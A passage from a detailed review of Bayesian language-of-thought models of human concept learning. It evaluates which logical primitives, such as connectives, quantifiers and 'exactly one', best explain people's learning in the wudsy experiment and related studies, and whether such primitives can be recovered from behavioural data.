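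The success of the normal forms also weakens the case for a rich library. Both contain only "and", "or" and "not", yet they score 83 and 95 points better than the grammar that combines the same three connectives freely. Restricting the format thus gives most of the improvement that adding a primitive does. The researchers suspect that the normal forms overfitted, since they did better than the best grammar on the training lists and worse on the held-out ones. The ranking also changes when grammars are compared on how well they predict the average accuracy for each rule. On that measure, "and", "or" and "not" do better than the winning grammar, with an R² of .70 compared with .60.

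Loo and colleagues also raise the possibility that people do not use "xor" or "if and only if" at all, and instead approximate such rules with combinations of simpler operations. An approximation could be right about most objects, and if different people used different approximations, their averaged answers might look much like slow learning of the exact rule.

The evidence against a library with only NAND or only NOR is much stronger. These grammars are more than 500 points behind the best one, a statistically significant difference, and almost 400 behind "and", "or" and "not". A learner with only NAND should also find "not (circle and blue)" easier than "circle and blue", but people's raw accuracy was higher on "circle and blue". Chance accuracy is the same for both rules, because each is true exactly where the other is false. Horn clauses also do significantly worse than the best grammar,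 though they are only 55 points behind "and", "or" and "not".

So people differ from a learner with a single all-purpose connective, such as NAND, in which rules they find simple. It is much less certain whether people's primitives include a biconditional, and whether any experiment could distinguish such similar sets of primitives is a separate question. Piantadosi and colleagues also limit the claim to what comes naturally in a task like theirs. People can understand NAND, and they might use it if given other examples or some priming.

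### Noise, memory and rationality

The fitted settings include the learner's assumptions about noise. For all the Boolean grammars, the model predicts people best when the learner assumes that a little under half of the labels follow the rule and the rest are random. The random labels are "yes" about half the time.

With these values, each mistake divides a rule's score by only three, compared with 19 in the worked example with 90% reliable labels. Yet the feedback in the experiment was always correct, so a learner who fully trusted it would drop a rule at the first counterexample.

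The memory setting weakens the evidence further. The fitted exponent is about −1. Positive examples keep their weight somewhat better than negative ones. By the last set of the experiment, there are 24 earlier sets with correct answers, but their weights add up to less than four:

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/24 ≈ 3.8

A wrong rule that misclassifies one object in ten makes about seven mistakes over 24 sets of about three objects each. If these mistakes are evenly spread, noise and decay together reduce their effect to that of slightly more than one fresh mistake, so the rule's score falls by a factor of only about 3.5. A learner who trusted every label would have rejected the rule at its first mistake.

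The prior also needed weakening. The temperature was generally above 1, so people's preference for short rules is weaker than the grammars alone would imply. Their preference for reusing a dimension is also weaker than in Rational Rules. In the best grammar, a feature's dimension is about equally likely to be colour, shape or size, and using one of them raises its probability next time from 33% to 43%, compared with 50% under the assumptions of Rational Rules.

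Piantadosi and colleagues write that people's behaviour in the experiment is "largely rational". They argue that people's errors mostly match the model's. If the evidence so far favours "circle", calling a blue circle wudsy is a sensible guess that happens to be wrong. The argument is convincing for errors of this kind, because an ideal learner that prefers short rules would make them too.

Noise and forgetting are departures from ideal learning, because an ideal learner would not ignore half of a set of perfectly reliable labels or discount old examples that are still on the screen. The model describes people well only after researchers have fitted these departures, so the results support the weaker claim that people weigh simplicity against evidence roughly as Bayes' rule prescribes but learn much less from the evidence than they could. Consistent with this, Loo and colleagues report that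 in the last quarter of the Boolean lists, a refitted version of the model with quantifiers favoured the correct label for 99.4% of objects, while people were right 93.2% of the time. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because it sets the model's single most probable answer against the average person, and a majority vote among the participants would probably also have beaten the average participant.

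The noise setting doesn't explain why people use so little of the evidence. Some participants may have paid little attention or failed to think of the right rule. Others may have noticed a counterexample but kept their rule because they had nothing better. Averaging adds to the uncertainty because individuals in the experiment often go from frequent errors to nearly perfect answers at different times. A group in which half the people have found the rule therefore looks like a single learner who half believes it. Lake and colleagues removed the noise from their own version of the model and trained a neural network to learn the deviations from people's answers, hoping to learn which mental processes such a parameter hides.

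### How fair is the exemplar baseline?

The exemplar model is more than 7,000 points behind the best grammar and explains only 55% of the variation in people's answers. Piantadosi and colleagues take this as evidence that approaches without structured rules miss something fundamental. The strength of that evidence depends on whether their exemplar model is good.

The researchers had to improvise an exemplar model, because such models normally compare single objects, while the experiment presents objects in sets and some of its rules depend on the whole set. They acknowledge that it is hard to know how an exemplar model should handle this. In their model, the distance between two objects is the sum of the weights of the dimensions on which they differ, with separate weights for shape, colour and size. To compare two sets, the model pairs up their objects to minimise the total distance, and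 adds a penalty if one set has more objects than the other. It then transfers the labels of earlier sets to the new one through these pairings, giving more influence to sets that are similar and recent.

The improvised model uses examples in a strange way for Boolean rules. Suppose a participant has seen a blue circle by itself and learned that it is wudsy. The next set has an identical blue circle and three other objects. An ordinary exemplar model would find a perfect match for the circle. The improvised model penalises the match because the first set has one object and the second has four, and it may give more weight to an earlier set of four objects that contains no blue circle.

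The model's weights also limit it. It has only five adjustable settings: the three weights for dimensions, the penalty for set size and the memory decay. It must therefore use the same weights for every rule, although only shape matters for "circle" and only colour matters for "blue". The exemplar model ALCOVE, by contrast, learns which dimensions to attend to in each problem. The rule models in the comparison also avoid this limitation, since each example can shift probability from rules about shape to rules about colour.

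An exemplar model that compared individual objects and adjusted its weights to each rule would almost certainly reduce the gap, but it might not close it, since ALCOVE explained only 21% of the variance across Feldman's 76 concepts. The comparison also omits RULEX, which did about as well as Rational Rules on the older category experiments. The result is therefore strong evidence against one particular exemplar model, but much weaker evidence against the idea that people rely partly on remembered examples.

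## Learning curves for rules with quantifiers

Of the 108 rules in the wudsy experiment, 74 depend on the other objects in the set, and people generally found them harder than the Boolean rules. When Piantadosi and colleagues rank all the rules by average accuracy, 25 of the 37 easiest are Boolean and the 35 hardest are all quantified. But people learned a few quantified rules quickly. "The only object in the set", "the only circle" and "one of the smallest" are among the 37 easiest.

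### Five families of primitives

Each additional primitive doubles the number of possible libraries, so testing them all was impractical. Fitting a single large grammar and discarding every primitive with a low fitted probability could have removed useful ones. For example, implication had slightly improved the best Boolean grammar despite its very low probability. Piantadosi and colleagues instead sorted the new primitives into five families and added whole families to the best Boolean library.

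| Family | Primitives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| First-order quantifiers | exists, forall | exists(blue, others(S)): another object is blue |
| Lambda expressions and relations | new variables; same object, shape, colour or size; larger; at least as large | λy. larger(x, y): x is larger than y |
| One or fewer | one-or-fewer | one-or-fewer(circle, S): the set has at most one circle |
| Exact counts | exactly-one, exactly-two, exactly-three | exactly-one(blue, S): the set has exactly one blue object |
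| Property quantifiers | exists-colour, exists-shape, exists-size | exists-colour(λP. forall(P, S)): there is a colour that all the objects have |

None of the exact counts is strictly necessary. A library with first-order quantifiers, lambda expressions and relations can express "exactly one object in S passes the test F" as

exists(λy. (F(y) and forall(λz. (F(z) implies equal(y, z)), S)), S)

In words, some object y passes the test, and any object z that passes it is y itself. Besides the two quantifiers, this takes two new variables, two connectives and a check that two objects are identical. The test F also appears twice, so a complicated test makes the rule even longer. "Exactly two" needs a third quantifier. With "one or fewer" in the library, there is a much shorter way to write "exactly one":

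exists(F, S) and one-or-fewer(F, S)

### Comparing 16 libraries

Libraries without lambda expressions and relations generally did poorly, so all the libraries in the main comparison include both. The other four families can each be present or absent, which gives 16 combinations. The researchers fitted and scored the libraries as before, but on all 108 rules.

| Quantifiers in the library | Score without property quantifiers | Score with property quantifiers |
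|---|---|---|
| exists, forall, one or fewer | −79,023 | −79,348 |
| exists, forall, one or fewer, exact counts | −79,096 | −79,997 |
| exists, forall | −79,330 | −79,908 |
| one or fewer | −79,463 | −80,262 |
| exists, forall, exact counts | −79,519 | −80,367 |
| one or fewer, exact counts | −79,864 | −80,435 |
| exact counts | −80,393 | −80,605 |
| none | −82,343 | −82,745 |

The best library has first-order quantifiers and "one or fewer". It scores 2,767 points higher than the best purely Boolean library, which scores −81,790. With roughly 180,000 held-out answers, it gives each answer a probability about 1.6% higher on average, in relative terms. It was significantly better than every other library in the table on a Wilcoxon test, even after correction for multiple comparisons. But Piantadosi and colleagues caution that they can't distinguish precisely between the top libraries, because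 the scores depend partly on which lists were held out.

The library in the bottom left of the table gives an idea of how large a difference in score has to be to be meaningful. It has lambda expressions and relations but no quantifiers, so it can refer only to the object x. Its relations can only compare x with itself, so "same shape" is always true and "larger" is always false. The library can therefore express exactly the same rules as the Boolean library it extends, yet it scores 498 points worse. In principle, the fitting procedure could have avoided nearly all of this loss by giving the useless primitives probabilities close to zero. Either it overfitted the training lists or the search for rules and settings was imperfect. The paper reports repeated runs only for the Boolean rules, so they do not show which explanation is right.

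A gap of 2,767 points is much larger than this, but the 73-point gap between the top two libraries is not. The data therefore strongly favour some kind of quantifier, but provide much weaker evidence about which one.

"One or fewer" does nearly as well by itself as "exists" and "forall" do together. This is less surprising than it seems, because x is itself a member of S and can be included in the count. "No other object has the same shape as x" becomes

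one-or-fewer(λy. same-shape(x, y), S)

since x always has its own shape and uses up the one permitted object. Putting "not" in front gives "another object has the same shape". The trick works for any test F if the rule counts the objects that either pass F or are identical to x. At most one object fits that description exactly when no other object passes F. With lambda expressions and the identity relation available, "one or fewer" can therefore express everything that "exists" and "forall" can. As with NAND and the ordinary connectives, the libraries differ only in how long the rules are.

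Piantadosi and colleagues conclude that people's primitives probably include first-order quantifiers and special operations for small numbers, such as "exactly one". The table gives little support for including "exactly one". Exact counts help a lot when the library has no other first-order quantifier, but they lower the score whenever it already has "exists" and "forall", or "one or fewer". The second-best library is the best one with exact counts added, and it scores slightly lower.

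The experiment was also a poor test of exact counts, since few of the rules involve them. Five rules contain the phrase "exactly one", and all five are among the 35 hardest. If "exactly one" were a readily available primitive, the rule "exactly one other element is blue" should be fairly easy.

### Which comparisons people find natural

In the best library, the fitted probabilities are higher for comparing objects by shape or colour than by size. As in the Boolean analysis, these probabilities partly reflect the researchers' choice of rules, because many rules contain "same shape" and only three contain "same size". But people's raw accuracy fits the same pattern. "Another object has the same shape", "another object has the same colour" and "another object has the same size" have the same structure and are equally likely to be true of an object in randomly generated sets. People found the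 size rule the hardest, and it is the only one of the three among the 35 hardest rules.

The grammar also assigns higher probability to quantifying over the other objects in the set than over the whole set. Piantadosi and colleagues connect this to the difficulty of a rule that makes every object wudsy if the set contains a triangle, and none otherwise. The rule is short, but an object's label depends on the set rather than on the object itself.

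Like implication, "one or fewer" has a low fitted probability (0.013), but a few examples are enough to overcome this handicap.

### When a Boolean rule is close enough

The best library explains 66% of the variation in how many people said "yes" to each object, compared with 88% for the best Boolean library on the Boolean rules. The 66% covers all 108 rules, so the figure for the quantified rules alone is probably lower. Piantadosi and colleagues suggest that the fit may be worse because the grammars are less accurate models of how people think about quantified rules, or because people give more varied answers when a rule is difficult.

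The second reason probably accounts for at least part of the drop. People who have found a rule give nearly the same answers, but those who haven't may be using different wrong rules or guessing. If the 20 or so people on a list are evenly split over an object, chance typically shifts the observed share of "yes" answers by about 11 percentage points, compared with 5 points if 95% tend to agree. No model can predict these chance shifts, so even a perfect model would have a lower R² on hard rules. The paper doesn't estimate this limit, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the model.

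The model does better at predicting each rule's average accuracy, with an R² of .78. The better Boolean grammars reach .60 to .70 on Boolean rules, and the model's figure is probably higher because the full set ranges from trivial rules to ones that perhaps nobody learned. But purely Boolean libraries reach .71 to .73 on the same 108 rules. They also explain 58% or 59% of the variation in single answers, although they can't express more than two-thirds of the rules. So quantifiers add only about seven percentage points.

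Boolean libraries do so well because many people never learned the quantified rules, and answered as if they had learned a simpler rule that is usually right. One of the quantified rules is "blue, and another object has the same shape". In the experiment's random sets, a blue object shares its shape with another object about 60% of the time. Someone who thinks the rule is just "blue" will be right about every object that isn't blue and about 60% of those that are, or 86% of the time overall. Guessing at random, with "yes" at the correct rate, would give only 68%. On this rule, the best library and the Boolean library fit people's learning curves about equally well.

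Compare this with "another object has the same colour". Here too, the rule is true of an object about 60% of the time, but the object's own features are no help, because blue, green and yellow objects are all equally likely to have a match. In the long run, no Boolean rule can do better than calling everything wudsy, which is right 60% of the time. People learned this rule relatively quickly. At first, both libraries predict their answers equally well, since the examples do not yet justify a quantifier. After roughly 20 to 40 objects, the predictions diverge, and people's answers follow the library with quantifiers. (The paper says 20 to 40 sets, but each list had only 25.)

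Piantadosi and colleagues acknowledge that such clear cases are relatively uncommon and that most quantified rules do not strongly distinguish the two kinds of library. The evidence for quantifiers therefore comes mainly from a minority of the 74 rules, so the overall score is a poor measure of how strong that evidence is. One rule that people clearly learn and that no Boolean rule can approximate is better evidence for quantifiers than dozens of rules that hardly anyone learns.

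The simpler rules that people learn in place of the correct one can also contain quantifiers. For "same shape as another object which is blue or green", people may have learned "same shape as another object", which ignores colour but still refers to the other objects in the set. Average accuracy can hide the people who learned the full rule. With "exactly one element is blue", a few participants became highly accurate while the rest kept making systematic mistakes. Inferring which rule each person learned would make better use of the data, and Piantadosi and colleagues call this an important next step.

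Some of the misfit seems to come from the model. For one of the paper's example rules, both libraries predict mistakes late in the list that people did not make. The researchers suggest that the model needs to handle uniqueness and small numbers better.

### Quantifying over properties

Adding quantifiers over properties (second-order quantification) lowers the score in all eight comparisons, by 212 to 901 points. Piantadosi and colleagues take this as strong evidence that second-order quantification is not a natural part of rule learning.

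Second-order logic proper can quantify over every possible property, which lets it express things that first-order logic can't. The primitives in this experiment are much weaker. They range over three colours, three shapes or three sizes, so one can replace them with a list. "There is a colour that all the objects have" is equivalent to

forall(blue, S) or forall(green, S) or forall(yellow, S)

As the paper points out, the property quantifiers therefore add no expressive power and only make some rules shorter.

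They may not even do that, because every library in the comparison already has the relation "same colour". Since x belongs to S, all the objects share a colour if they all have the same colour as x:

forall(λy. same-colour(x, y), S)

This is about as short as the version with a property quantifier, and the relations for shape and size work in the same way, so the property quantifiers could help little. Adding useless primitives to the library without quantifiers caused a similar drop of a few hundred points. The result suggests that people didn't need property quantifiers for these rules, but not that they would avoid them where they were useful.

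The experiment tests which rules people spontaneously consider when all they have is a sequence of labelled examples, without conversation or background knowledge to guide them. It doesn't test what people are able to think. Piantadosi and colleagues say it may seem obvious that people can think first-order thoughts, such as "Some dog adored Lindsay", and second-order ones as well, but it isn't obvious whether they would consider such rules in this setting. They expect that people could learn rules with higher-order quantifiers in other situations.

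### Counting objects and counting features

An earlier experiment was a better test of whether property quantifiers are useful. Kemp's *Quantification and the language of thought* compared two sets of eight cards with the same logical structure. In one set, each card showed one square that could have any combination of three features: a border, dots and a slash. In the other, each card showed three squares, each of which either had or lacked its own feature. A rule such as "at least two are present" quantifies over features in the first set and over objects in the second.

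Twenty adults each learned ten ways of dividing one version's cards into two groups of four. All eight cards were on the screen, with red or blue borders to mark the groups, and people could drag them around for as long as they liked. The borders then disappeared, and people had to sort the cards from memory, returning to the learning phase if they made a mistake. Kemp measured the share of each person's total learning time spent on each division.

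The ten divisions are a finer version of Shepard's six types. In Shepard's scheme, swapping a feature's two values, such as black and white, leaves the type unchanged. But "present" and "absent" aren't interchangeable if people can count how many features are present, so some of the types split into two or three.

Kemp predicted the learning times from the length of the shortest formula in each of four languages: one with only Boolean connectives, one that can also quantify over objects, one that can also quantify over features, and one that can do both. Length is the number of basic statements, such as "square a has its feature" or "x and y are different objects". "At least two of the three squares have their feature" takes five basic statements in Boolean logic, but only two with quantifiers over objects:

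for every x there is a y such that y is not x and y has its feature

This would be false if only one square had its feature, because no other square could serve as y when x is that square. The rule "one or all three", which is type VI and normally the hardest of Shepard's types, drops from ten basic statements to four. A language that quantifies only over objects does not shorten the rule in this way for cards with one square, because there is only one object to quantify over.

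The table shows the correlation between formula length and learning time, rounded to one decimal place.

| Language | One square, three features | Three squares |
|---|---|---|
| Boolean connectives only | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| with quantifiers over objects | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| with quantifiers over features | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| with both | 0.3 | 0.8 |

Only the language with quantifiers over objects but not features predicts both versions well. The versions differed most for "at least two" and "one or all three", which took a smaller share of people's time when the cards had three squares. (One sentence in the paper states the opposite, but it contradicts the prediction reported as confirmed in the same paragraph.) With three squares, 18 of 20 written descriptions of these two divisions referred to counting or quantification, compared with 3 of 20 when the cards had one square.

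This result is better evidence against property quantifiers than the wudsy experiment provides. Here, such quantifiers would have shortened the rule "one or all three features" from ten basic statements to four, but people did not find the rule correspondingly easy. The three descriptions that did mention quantities suggest that people can count features but do so less readily. Kemp therefore proposes that a fuller theory might allow quantification over features with a higher complexity penalty.

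The study is small, though, with ten people per version and ten points per correlation. Three separate squares may also be easier to count by eye than three different markings on one square. That would produce the same pattern even if people's mental language treated objects and features alike.

Kemp's results also bear on the biconditional, which improved the fit to Boolean rules in the wudsy experiment. If the language could state that two features have the same value, the biconditional should be easier than all of the other ten divisions except the single-feature rule, but people did not find it that easy. As with xor and Shepard's types, this is evidence against a primitive with high prior probability, but not against one that people use only occasionally.

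Other evidence comes from how people learn social relations. Social psychologists had found that when the items were relations within a group of three, type VI was easier than types III, IV and V. Some took this as a sign that people have a special principle for social learning. Kemp argues that no such principle is needed, because quantifiers shorten the rule for social relations just as they do for squares.

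### A wider range of domains

Kemp, Goodman and Tenenbaum had already applied description length to whole systems of relations in *Learning and using relational theories*. They propose that people represent such a system in a logical language and find it more complex the longer its description is. They report two experiments that support this proposal.

In *Exploring the conceptual universe*, Kemp (2012) went on to map the possible domains systematically. Each domain combines objects, features and relations in a different way, and the domains include both artificial figures and real systems such as kinship. According to Piantadosi and colleagues, the length of the shortest logical description closely fits people's behaviour across 11 domains, and people again tend to quantify over objects rather than features.

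This breadth complements the wudsy experiment. The researchers chose its rules by hand because they looked interesting, and warn that the rules may not be representative of human concepts. The two approaches also use different data. Kemp's model relates each concept to its shortest description, while the Bayesian rule model predicts answers after every set of examples. Their agreement makes it less likely that the preference for quantifying over objects comes from one method or one selection of rules.

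### Do variables make a rule longer?

To compare two objects, a rule in the wudsy grammar has to introduce a new variable, which lowers the rule's prior probability. The model therefore assumes that using variables takes mental effort.

Overlan, Jacobs and Piantadosi (2017), in *Learning abstract visual concepts via probabilistic program induction*, tested a model in which rules can bind variables. A variable can stand for different things each time a rule is applied, but it must stand for the same thing throughout a single application. A rule with a variable can therefore state that two parts of a figure match without specifying what they are. In the experiment, people saw examples of a visual concept and then judged which new items belonged to it.

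The model infers a probability distribution over short programs, some of whose primitives involve chance. It matched people's judgements closely and did significantly better than two exemplar models. One measured similarity between strings of symbols that described the items, and the other measured visual similarity using features from an image-recognition neural network. This comparison is fairer than the one with the improvised exemplar model in the wudsy experiment, although neither exemplar model here could represent the variables that the concepts required.

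Further results suggested that people bind variables automatically, so binding adds nothing to a rule's complexity. If the same is true in the wudsy experiment, the grammar makes rules such as "another object has the same colour" longer than they are for people. The fitted probabilities can partly compensate by making new variables highly probable, but each variable still adds some complexity as long as the grammar has other ways to write a test. But a variable that stands for a part of one figure may be easier to handle than one that ranges over all the other objects in a set, so variables could still add complexity for people in the wudsy experiment.

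## Can the primitives be recovered from behaviour?

Comparing how well different libraries fit people's answers only makes sense if different libraries produce recognisably different answers. Researchers had generally assumed that they do, as Carcassi points out in *Simple Languages of Thought can be Recovered from Learning Data*. The assumption is hard to check with human participants, because nobody knows which library they have. Carcassi and Szymanik therefore simulated learners with libraries they had chosen, and tested whether an analyst who saw only the learners' answers could identify the library.

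### Simulated learners with known libraries

The objects in the simulations have four features with two values each, which gives 16 objects and 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible categories. The analyst must choose among 358 libraries of connectives, each of which can express every category. Szymanik explains in *Abstracting (in) the Language of Thought* that a category's prior probability depends on the length of its shortest formula in the learner's library.

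In the first design, a learner sees 1, 5, 10 or 15 members of a category and judges the remaining objects by averaging over all the categories that could be correct. The analyst then uses Bayes' rule to raise the probability of libraries that predicted the learners' answers well. Carcassi and Szymanik ran one simulated experiment for each combination of 358 libraries, four numbers of examples, six group sizes (from 1 to 250 learners) and three strengths of preference for short formulas, or 25,776 in total. The analyst recovered libraries better with more learners and, in general, with a stronger preference for short formulas.

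The number of learners an analyst needs to test depends on how strongly learners prefer short rules. In the first section's example, the evidence fits both "red or square" and "red xor square". If each connective halves a rule's prior, a learner without xor has an 89% chance of accepting a red square, and a learner with xor has a 50% chance. If the learners lack xor and the analyst initially considers both libraries equally probable, the analyst needs answers to this question from roughly nine learners to become 95% sure that they lack it. If each connective divided the prior by only √2, the 89% would fall to 74% and the analyst would need about 25 learners. If each connective divided it by eight, four or five learners would be enough.

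The second design resembles the wudsy experiment. Learners judge all 16 objects one at a time and get feedback after each. The analyst stops after 250 learners, or earlier if one library reaches a probability of 95%. When the preference for short formulas was strong, the analyst recovered most of the libraries and rarely settled on a wrong one. Choosing each object to be as informative as possible about the library worked no better than choosing objects at random.

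In both designs, libraries with fewer connectives were easier to recover, so the large libraries are the most likely to remain hard to tell apart. One probable reason is that a new primitive shortens fewer rules when the library is already large. Adding "and" to a library that has only NAND cuts "red and square" from three connectives to one and also shortens many longer rules. Adding the biconditional to a library that already has "not" and xor cuts "red if and only if square" from two connectives to one, but leaves most other short rules the same length.

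Rich libraries of primitives are the hardest to confirm, which is a problem for Piantadosi and colleagues' conclusion that people have one. Szymanik concludes that the approach may be productive only if researchers propose simple libraries, and that the field needs better theories, not just a brute-force search through possible libraries.

The simulations also give the analyst several advantages. All the learners in a simulated experiment have the same library, which is always one of the 358 candidates. They calculate their posteriors exactly, and they do prefer categories with short formulas. The analyst has to infer only the library, whereas Piantadosi and colleagues also had to estimate the learner's noise, memory and temperature and the probability of each expansion. Their best Boolean grammar has 27 free parameters. The simulations therefore show that the method can work when the model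 of the learner is correct, but they can't show that the model is correct for people. Szymanik expects recovery from real data to be much harder.

### Adding primitives that should fail

*Bayesian validation of grammar productions for the language of thought* (Romano, Salles and colleagues, 2018) tested the method on real data by giving the model primitives that people almost certainly don't have. Romano and colleagues started with the "language of geometry", a grammar that Amalric and colleagues had developed to describe paths around the corners of an octagon. The grammar has 12 basic moves, such as a step clockwise or a reflection, and ways to join and repeat them. Romano and colleagues added 11 arbitrary moves, such as squaring the number of the current corner to find the next one, or looking up a digit of π.

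The data came from 23 French adults who had watched the beginning of a sequence and predicted the next corners, up to a total of eight. A sequence has about 547,000 possible descriptions on average in the enlarged grammar, so the analysis had to infer the descriptions and the probabilities of the primitives together. It alternated between two steps:

1. Draw a description for each sequence, favouring those that are more probable under the current settings.
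2. Draw new probabilities for the primitives, based on how often the chosen descriptions use each one.

The arbitrary moves ended up with much lower probabilities than the geometrical ones. So the method can reject bad primitives, but these were easy to reject. A harder test would add moves that people might plausibly use. Amalric and colleagues had also chosen sequences that were short in the original grammar, which gave the original moves an advantage that didn't depend on how people think, much as "blue" and "circle" had in the wudsy experiment.

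Comparing groups that saw the same sequences reduces this problem. Romano and colleagues repeated the analysis, using only the original moves, for 24 preschoolers and for an ideal player who never makes a mistake. The ideal player relied on repetition the most, followed by the adults and then the children. The choice of sequences alone can't explain the difference between adults and children, but the children's mistakes might. A mistake can break a regular pattern, and the analysis then describes the broken pattern as if the child had intended it.

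### Present but hardly used

Romano and colleagues propose removing any primitive whose inferred probability is below some threshold. Piantadosi and colleagues decided against this because the primitive "implies", with a fitted probability of about 0.001, still slightly improved their best Boolean grammar.

The natural logarithm of 0.001 is about −7, so using "implies" lowers a rule's log probability by about 7. With the fitted noise, each object that the rule gets right and a rival gets wrong multiplies the rule's odds against that rival by about three, which adds 1.1 to the log odds. Six or seven such objects would offset the penalty if they all counted fully. Older examples count less, so the number rises to about 13 with three objects per set. This agrees with Piantadosi and colleagues' estimate of 10 to 15 objects.

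They conclude that a handful of examples can easily overcome the handicap, but they assume that the rival gets every one of those objects wrong. A rival that is wrong about one object in ten loses only a factor of about 3.5 over 24 sets, while the handicap is a factor of about 1,000. A temperature of 2 would reduce the handicap to about 32, which is still far more than 3.5.

"Circle implies blue" means the same as "not circle, or blue", so no amount of evidence can distinguish the two. Suppose that "or" and "not" each had a probability of 0.1, and "implies" had a probability of 0.001. The version with "or" and "not" would then have ten times the prior probability of the version with "implies", and removing "implies" from the library would lower their combined prior by only 9%. A learner who has "implies" but hardly ever uses it would therefore behave almost exactly like a learner who lacks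 it.

### Different expressions for the same objects

The same problem affects "not", a much more familiar primitive. Every object in the wudsy experiment is a circle, a square or a triangle, so "not circle" and "square or triangle" pick out the same objects. Colours and sizes also have three values each, so similar replacements work for them. If "not" applies to a longer expression, one can first move it inwards. For example, "not (circle and blue)" becomes "not circle, or not blue", and then

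square or triangle or green or yellow

In this experiment, a library with only "and" and "or" can therefore express every Boolean rule.

The versions with and without "not" differ in length, so how quickly people learn such rules still provides some evidence about whether "not" is a primitive. With only three shapes, people who had learned "not circle" would give the same answers as people who had learned "square or triangle", so a more direct test would be to add a fourth shape after the rule has been learned. Someone who had learned "not circle" should say that a star is wudsy, and someone who had learned "square or triangle" should say that it isn't.

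### Settings that imitate a primitive

Changing the learner's other settings can have the same effect on an answer as changing its library. Suppose that 67% of people call the red square wudsy. One explanation is that people lack xor and have a temperature of 3, which makes the rule "red or square" only twice as probable as the longer paraphrase of "red xor square", instead of eight times. Another is that people have a temperature of 1 and a library that includes xor, but that xor is half as probable as "or".

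Data from other rules can separate these explanations. A higher temperature weakens every preference for short rules, whereas the probability of xor matters only when a rule with xor is a plausible candidate. This is a good reason to fit one set of parameters to many rules at once, as Piantadosi and colleagues did. But only three of their Boolean rules were built on xor, so they had little data for estimating its probability.

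Some parameters can't be separated by any amount of data. If the likelihood is e^(−b × Q), where Q is the number of mistakes, and the model also raises it to the power 1/T, then only the ratio b/T affects the learner's posterior. Setting b to 4 and T to 2 gives the same result as setting b to 2 and T to 1. *Compositional diversity in visual concept learning* uses a model with separate temperatures for the prior and the likelihood, two likelihood parameters, and the grammar's probabilities. To limit the number of free parameters, it fits only the grammar probabilities that have a psychological meaning and keeps the rest uniform.

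The conclusions also depend on the assumed way of choosing between descriptions. Amalric and colleagues predicted people's next moves on the octagon from the shortest description of each sequence, and their model explained the children's answers adequately only when it penalised rotational symmetry. Romano and colleagues instead considered all possible descriptions, and found a slightly higher probability for rotational symmetry in children (0.06) than in adults (0.05). The first analysis thus suggests that children avoid this primitive, while the second suggests that they use it at least as much as adults do.

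Romano and colleagues explain that the results need not conflict, because a primitive can be missing from a sequence's shortest description and still be common in its other descriptions. The two approaches also agree closely about whole sequences. When sequences of the same length are grouped by the length of their shortest description, the average probability in each group falls as that description gets longer, almost exactly as theory predicts (R² between 0.94 and 0.99). So two models can give nearly the same results for which sequences are simple and still differ in how important a single primitive appears.

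The learner might not use formulas at all. *Neural Networks Track the Logical Complexity of Boolean Concepts* (2022) reports that neural networks and the language of thought hypothesis give similar predictions about how much effort a category takes to learn, though the agreement varies substantially with the operators in the library. People could therefore find categories with short formulas easier to learn without having those formulas in mind.

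### One posterior for many people

Each wudsy fit treats the answers of about 20 people as if they came from one posterior. Piantadosi and colleagues call this a testable assumption and say that researchers should look for alternatives if it leads to poor fits. But a good fit doesn't confirm the assumption.

Suppose half the participants have xor as a primitive and the other half don't. In the example with the red square, the first half say "yes" 50% of the time and the second half 89% of the time, so the overall share is 69%. A single library in which xor is a little less than half as probable as "or" predicts the same share. An analyst who assumed one library for everyone would conclude that all the participants have xor and use it occasionally, when in fact half of them don't have it and the other half use it more often than that.

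To detect the two groups, researchers would need to test the same people on several rules for which xor matters and check whether the same ones favour xor each time. The wudsy data are poorly suited to this because most participants learned only a few rules and hardly any of the rules involve xor.

### Libraries that change during the experiment

The fits also assume that each person's library stays the same from one rule to the next. Tano, Romano and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a more flexible Language of Thought*, tested this by giving two groups of people different practice. The screen showed 16 objects, one for each combination of four coloured lights, with bold outlines around the members of the concept. Participants studied the objects and then picked out the members from memory, repeating the test after each failed attempt. The researchers measured the total time each concept took.

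After an easy first concept, 23 people learned three concepts built on xor, such as "green xor blue". Another 21 learned three concepts built on "or" and "and" instead. Both groups then learned the same two test concepts. The relevant colours varied at random, so continuing to watch the same light didn't help.

| Test concept | Average time after xor practice | Average time after ordinary practice |
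|---|---|---|
| A and (B xor C) | 111 seconds | 214 seconds |
| A and (B or C) | 143 seconds | 76 seconds |

The xor group learned the first concept almost twice as fast as the other group, but took almost twice as long on the second. They seem to have come to expect xor after only three concepts and several minutes of practice. Practice with harder concepts hadn't simply made them better at the task, since they were slower on the second concept.

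Tano and colleagues compared two Bayesian models of the learning times, one with a fixed grammar and one with a grammar that changes with experience. In the changing grammar, each expansion has a weight that sets its probability. After every concept, the weight grows by how much the learner's formulas used the expansion, averaged over the posterior. Xor's weight starts at about 0.0001, compared with 1 for the other expansions. The first xor concept raises it slightly, which makes xor more likely to appear in the formulas for the next concept, so the growth speeds up. For the xor group, the changing grammar explained 96% of the variation in average learning times, compared with 73% for the fixed one. For the other group, the two models did about equally well, at 72% and 71%. These fits cover only six concepts per group, so the difference between the groups on the test concepts is stronger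 evidence.

Tano and colleagues describe the change as the addition of a new primitive, xor, to the library. But in their model, xor has a tiny probability from the beginning, and they treat the two descriptions as interchangeable. Their data can't distinguish someone who builds xor during the experiment from someone who has always had it and starts to expect it.

In either case, the results of a library comparison depend partly on what people have practised, including during the experiment. Tano and colleagues apply this argument even to the library with only NAND, which clearly lost. In their view, that result shows only that NAND isn't very useful for describing the world as people currently find it.

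### Classes of libraries, not a unique list

Learning data can still rule out many libraries of primitives. Two libraries that give very different lengths to many rules predict very different answers, if the way the learner weighs simplicity and evidence is held fixed. This is why the wudsy data can distinguish a library containing only NAND from one containing "and", "or" and "not", and a library with quantifiers from one without. These conclusions apply to adults with ordinary experience, but they don't depend on the exact probability of any one primitive.

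We can't identify a unique list of primitives from the data. Libraries predict nearly the same answers if they differ only in a primitive that is rarely used or that can be expressed briefly using the others, and small changes to the learner's settings can hide the remaining difference. The four best Boolean grammars in the wudsy experiment are therefore best treated as one class of nearly equivalent libraries. Only two of them include the biconditional, so their success doesn't show whether people have it as a primitive.

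Experiments designed to test a particular primitive, with new feature values or several relevant rules for each person, would help more than adding participants. Szymanik also describes attempts to infer primitives from other kinds of behaviour, such as how languages name the numbers from 1 to 99 and which conclusions people draw from pairs of statements like "all A are B" and "all B are C". These studies make different assumptions about the learner than the learning models do, so a primitive that also appeared in them would be less likely to be a by-product of the models' assumptions.

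## How individuals search for a rule

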